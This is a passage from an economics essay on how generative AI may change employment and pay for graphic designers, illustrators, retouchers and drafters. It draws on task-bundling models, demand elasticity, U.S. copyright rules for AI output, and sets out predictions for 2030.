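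The comparison can't show that a particular client replaced a particular freelancer. Many people who make pictures in ChatGPT do it for fun and would never have hired an artist. The data also leave out Canva, Midjourney and Adobe's tools, so they probably understate how much design work people do with AI. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if readers conclude that AI and freelancers can prosper together.

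### Scoring generative AI on the same features

The table applies the six features used for the older trades to generative AI in late 2026. Like the earlier scores, these are judgements.

| Trade | Mostly routine? | Could customers do it themselves? | Holds the brief? | Elastic demand? | Expert tasks removed? | Answerable for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | No | Simple jobs, yes; large projects, rarely | Usually | Perhaps | Some image-making and layout | To the client |
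| Illustrators | No | Often, for everyday pictures | Partly | Unclear | Drawing, yes; ideas, partly | No |
| Retouchers | No | Yes, including some difficult pictures | Rarely | Unclear | Much of the remaining judgement | No |
| Drafters | Partly | Architects and engineers, increasingly | No | Unclear | Mostly not yet | Partly, but others sign |

The share of routine work in a job has lost most of its value as a predictor of whether the job will be automated. Generative models learn from examples rather than written rules, so a task can be hard to describe and still be easy to automate. Illustrators are therefore no longer safe, even though little of their work is routine.

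The largest change is in what customers can do for themselves. For illustrators, that score has moved from "rarely" to "often". Designers used to benefit because they were the customers taking over specialists' work, but now their own clients can do some of the design work.

Autor and Thompson's model predicts that removing an expert task such as drawing will lower pay and bring more people into the occupation. More people are probably making pictures, but most of them are marketing assistants, teachers and café owners, whom statisticians won't count as illustrators.

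### Taste, demand, bundles and copyright

Adobe's researchers argue that AI makes judgement more valuable. When a model can produce a hundred versions of a poster, someone has to choose one, persuade the client and take the blame if it offends people. Autor's O-ring argument supports the same conclusion, since a good choice is worth more when every other step is reliable. The professionals Adobe interviewed reported steady demand for advertisements and other high-stakes work.

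Choosing takes less time than drawing, so one art director may be enough for a team that used to need five illustrators. Clients can also lower their standards, as designers did when they began setting their own type. Several people told Adobe that they were making fewer social media pictures because clients now generated acceptable ones. Responsibility for the work may protect only the job of the person who signs it off, as it did in drafting.

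Cheaper pictures could also increase demand enough to offset the work that clients take over. In the formula used for the older trades, employment stays level if the occupation's remaining share of the work, s, equals A^(1 − ε). If AI triples a designer's output (A = 3) and the elasticity of demand, ε, is 1.5, designers can lose 42 per cent of the work to clients without losing any jobs. If the elasticity is 0.5, designers lose jobs even when clients take over none of the work.

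Some evidence suggests that AI-related projects are larger. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related posts than for other posts in the same category and month. AI-related hourly contracts involved 41 per cent more hours than other hourly contracts, but their rates were barely higher. AI may lead clients to attempt more, but clients with big projects may also be more likely to mention AI.

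Adobe's figure for rising demand is weaker. Adobe reports that American creative job postings rose by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026, but it took the first count from three job sites and the second from a data company. The change of source could easily produce a difference of that size.

New occupations may appear too. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that new kinds of work pay a premium, especially when technology creates them, but that the premium fades as more people learn the skills. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold such jobs, so a 50-year-old illustrator may not get one.

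Another reply is that employers buy whole jobs, not separate tasks. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Where this is costly, the job is a strong bundle. Notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance on a talk by Garicano use radiology as an example, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. A designer who runs a company's rebranding has a fairly strong bundle, since the logo, signs and website have to work together. A single magazine illustration is easy to separate from other work.

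Strong bundles don't protect every worker. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A design studio might keep its art director but cut the junior who made the banners. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add that when AI does a task, the worker may need only enough skill to check the result. Someone with another main job could then do the checking.

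The protection a job gets from bundling tasks together can also end suddenly. *Workflows and Automation* presents a model in which automating the first few of a group of related tasks has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the remaining tasks has a much larger effect. If design works like this, several years of stable employment would be weak evidence that the next few will be stable too.

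Copyright gives some clients a reason to keep paying people. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) says the law protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that prompts alone don't meet this standard. The Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the resulting image included a human hand that nobody had asked for.

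A publisher with a new cartoon character therefore has good reason to hire an illustrator, because competitors might be free to copy a generated one, but a company illustrating this week's newsletter has little reason to worry about copying. Clients can also have a designer rework a generated picture and claim copyright in the changes, and reworking takes fewer hours than drawing from scratch. The ruling may not last, since the Office limited it to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

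### Winners and losers within an occupation

Two people with the same job title can fare very differently. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and give each worker a different level of skill at each one. Pay depends on the worker's average skill, weighted by the time the job devotes to each task. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. If the automated task took up a share *a* of the working day, the worker's pay, measured in logarithms, changes by

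a × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

plus a change that is the same for everyone in the occupation.

Suppose two illustrators, Ann and Ben, each spend 40 per cent of their time rendering finished pictures and the rest on ideas and clients. On the model's logarithmic scale, Ann scores 0.5 at rendering and 0.1 at the other work, and Ben's scores are the reverse. If AI takes over all the rendering, Ann's pay falls by about 15 per cent and Ben's rises by about 17 per cent, not counting any change that affects them both.

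In a 2025 version of the study, Freund and Mann simulated what would happen if AI took over processing and analysing records. In the simulation, office workers who specialised in that task moved to other occupations and lost pay. Those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating people stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to newcomers whom the records work had kept out.

That version held the price of each occupation's output fixed, so customers would buy any amount at that price. The 2026 version lets prices change and finds that, on average, moderate exposure to AI raises pay and high exposure lowers it. In slides from June 2026, Freund and Mann report that the biggest gains and the biggest losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. They describe the losers as "trapped" because AI also lowers what they could earn in their next-best jobs.

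By this reasoning, AI will hurt illustrators whom clients hire for their polished drawing and help those hired for their ideas. It may also bring in competitors who have good ideas but can't draw. The estimates are a poor guide to the art trades because they cover language models and sort all work into about 93 broad groups. The model also assumes that skills never change and that each worker does every task in the job that a machine doesn't, so it leaves out cases where clients take over the remaining work, as designers did with typesetting. It is therefore more useful for predicting who gains within an occupation than how many jobs will be left.

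### Predictions for four trades

These predictions run to 2030 and assume that clients and employers change their habits over several years. Adoption could be faster than it was for CAD, which required expensive workstations. Jones reports that Adobe has added AI to programs designers already use, for between $2 and $7.50 more a month. The speed of job losses affects how much people suffer. An occupation that loses a fifth of its jobs over ten years shrinks by 2.2 per cent a year, which ordinary turnover can absorb. If the same loss happens in two years, the rate is more than 10 per cent a year, and employers will have to dismiss people.

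If clients use AI mainly for small jobs such as logos and banners, employment of graphic designers will fall, but by less than a fifth. Suppose small jobs take up 30 per cent of designers' hours and clients start doing half of that work themselves. With an elasticity of 1, employment would fall by 15 per cent. American employers had 197,830 graphic designers on their payrolls in May 2025. A count below about 158,000 in 2030 would refute the prediction, unless employment of other kinds of designers had fallen just as fast. A count above the 2025 level would also refute it, because it would show that demand had grown by more than the work clients took over. Faster adoption would eliminate the most jobs if AI could manage a whole project, including the client's revisions, because clients could then do the large jobs themselves too. In that case, the occupation would probably shrink by more than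 a fifth.

Small commissions for illustrators should fall steeply, provided clients remain willing to use pictures they can't fully copyright. Commissions for children's books, pictures of new medical procedures and work by artists with a recognised style should fall less. Official statistics don't count illustrators separately, so the best test would be to count commissioned pictures in a fixed set of magazines and company websites in 2022 and 2030. If the number of small commissions had held steady, the prediction would be wrong. If AI were adopted faster, illustrators who lost small commissions would compete for larger ones sooner, so fees could fall even for work that AI does badly.

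Retouchers are likely to lose simple work first. According to CreativePro's *Generative AI for Digital Artists*, AI helps most with selecting objects, once among the most laborious parts of a Photoshop artist's job. In Adobe's survey, 58 per cent of American photo professionals made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds, and 45 per cent used it for colour and tone. If these tools become reliable enough to run without supervision, retailers will send fewer product photographs to firms in India and Bangladesh for retouching. This prediction will be wrong if retailers' invoices for 2030 show as many outsourced pictures per product as in 2022, at the same price after inflation. If adoption is faster, retailers might generate the whole product picture, leaving no photograph to retouch, much as printers eliminated film stripping when they stopped using film.

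The number of drafters relative to the architects and engineers they work for should keep falling if AI becomes able to produce reliable drawings from a building model. The ChatGPT data shows little sign of this, since 3D modelling and CAD barely appear in it, but a chat window is poorly suited to drawing buildings. In the 2025 household survey, there were 4.0 drafters per hundred architects and engineers. A three-year average at or above that level around 2030 would refute the prediction.

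Faster adoption would hurt drafters by making delegation pointless. If AI cut an hour's drawing to five minutes, delegating it would be worthwhile only if the architect could explain and check it in about a minute and a half, down from the 19 minutes calculated earlier.
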